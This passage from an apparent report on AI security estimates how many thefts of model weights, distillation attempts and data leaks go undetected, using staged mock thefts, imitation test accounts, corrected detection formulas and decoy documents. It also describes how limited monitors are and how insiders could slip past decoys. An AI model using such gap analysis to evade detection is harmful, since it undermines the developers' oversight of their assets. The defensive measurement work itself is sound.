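Manufacturers know roughly how many chips they have made, so the total at risk of diversion is roughly known. For valuable model weights, no public register lists who holds them, how many copies each holder keeps or how many people can access them. The known cases are hardly a better basis for an estimate, because they consist of only a leak or two and the discovered intrusions.

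The staged thefts that RAND calls for would also show a company what a clean record is worth. If its security staff notice 8 of 20 mock thefts, its detection probability is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%. If real thefts happen at random and the staff notice a share d of them, a year with no known theft is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to

3 ÷ d thefts

At a 40% detection rate, the limit is 7.5 thefts a year, and across the whole interval it ranges from about 5 to 16. A year with no detected thefts gives much assurance only to a company that would notice nearly every theft, and even that company couldn't rule out two or three a year.

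Companies could estimate how much distillation they miss in a similar way. A developer could open test accounts that imitate a competitor's, spread requests for one narrow skill across them, and measure what share its monitors flag. Dividing the number of real accounts caught by that share would give a rough total. Anthropic could use this to judge whether the 24,000 accounts it found were most of the total or only the careless ones.

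Owners could also sample the models that other people publish. The test has errors in both directions, so they would have to correct the result:

true share = (share that match − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of derived models the test detects − false-positive rate)

At Stemma's rates (87.8% detected, 1% false positives), if 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen public models matched, the true share would be about (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.878 − 0.01), or 1.2%. Some of those models might be licensed, and the sample would exclude models their holders keep private.

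Undetected diversion is even harder to estimate for data. An owner could test a sample of public models for planted records, but documents like the ones Ding took may never go into a model. Someone can read them, apply the idea and delete the file. Decoy documents would help a company estimate how often intruders open its files, if it scattered the decoys at random among the real ones. The estimate would leave out insiders who know which files are real.
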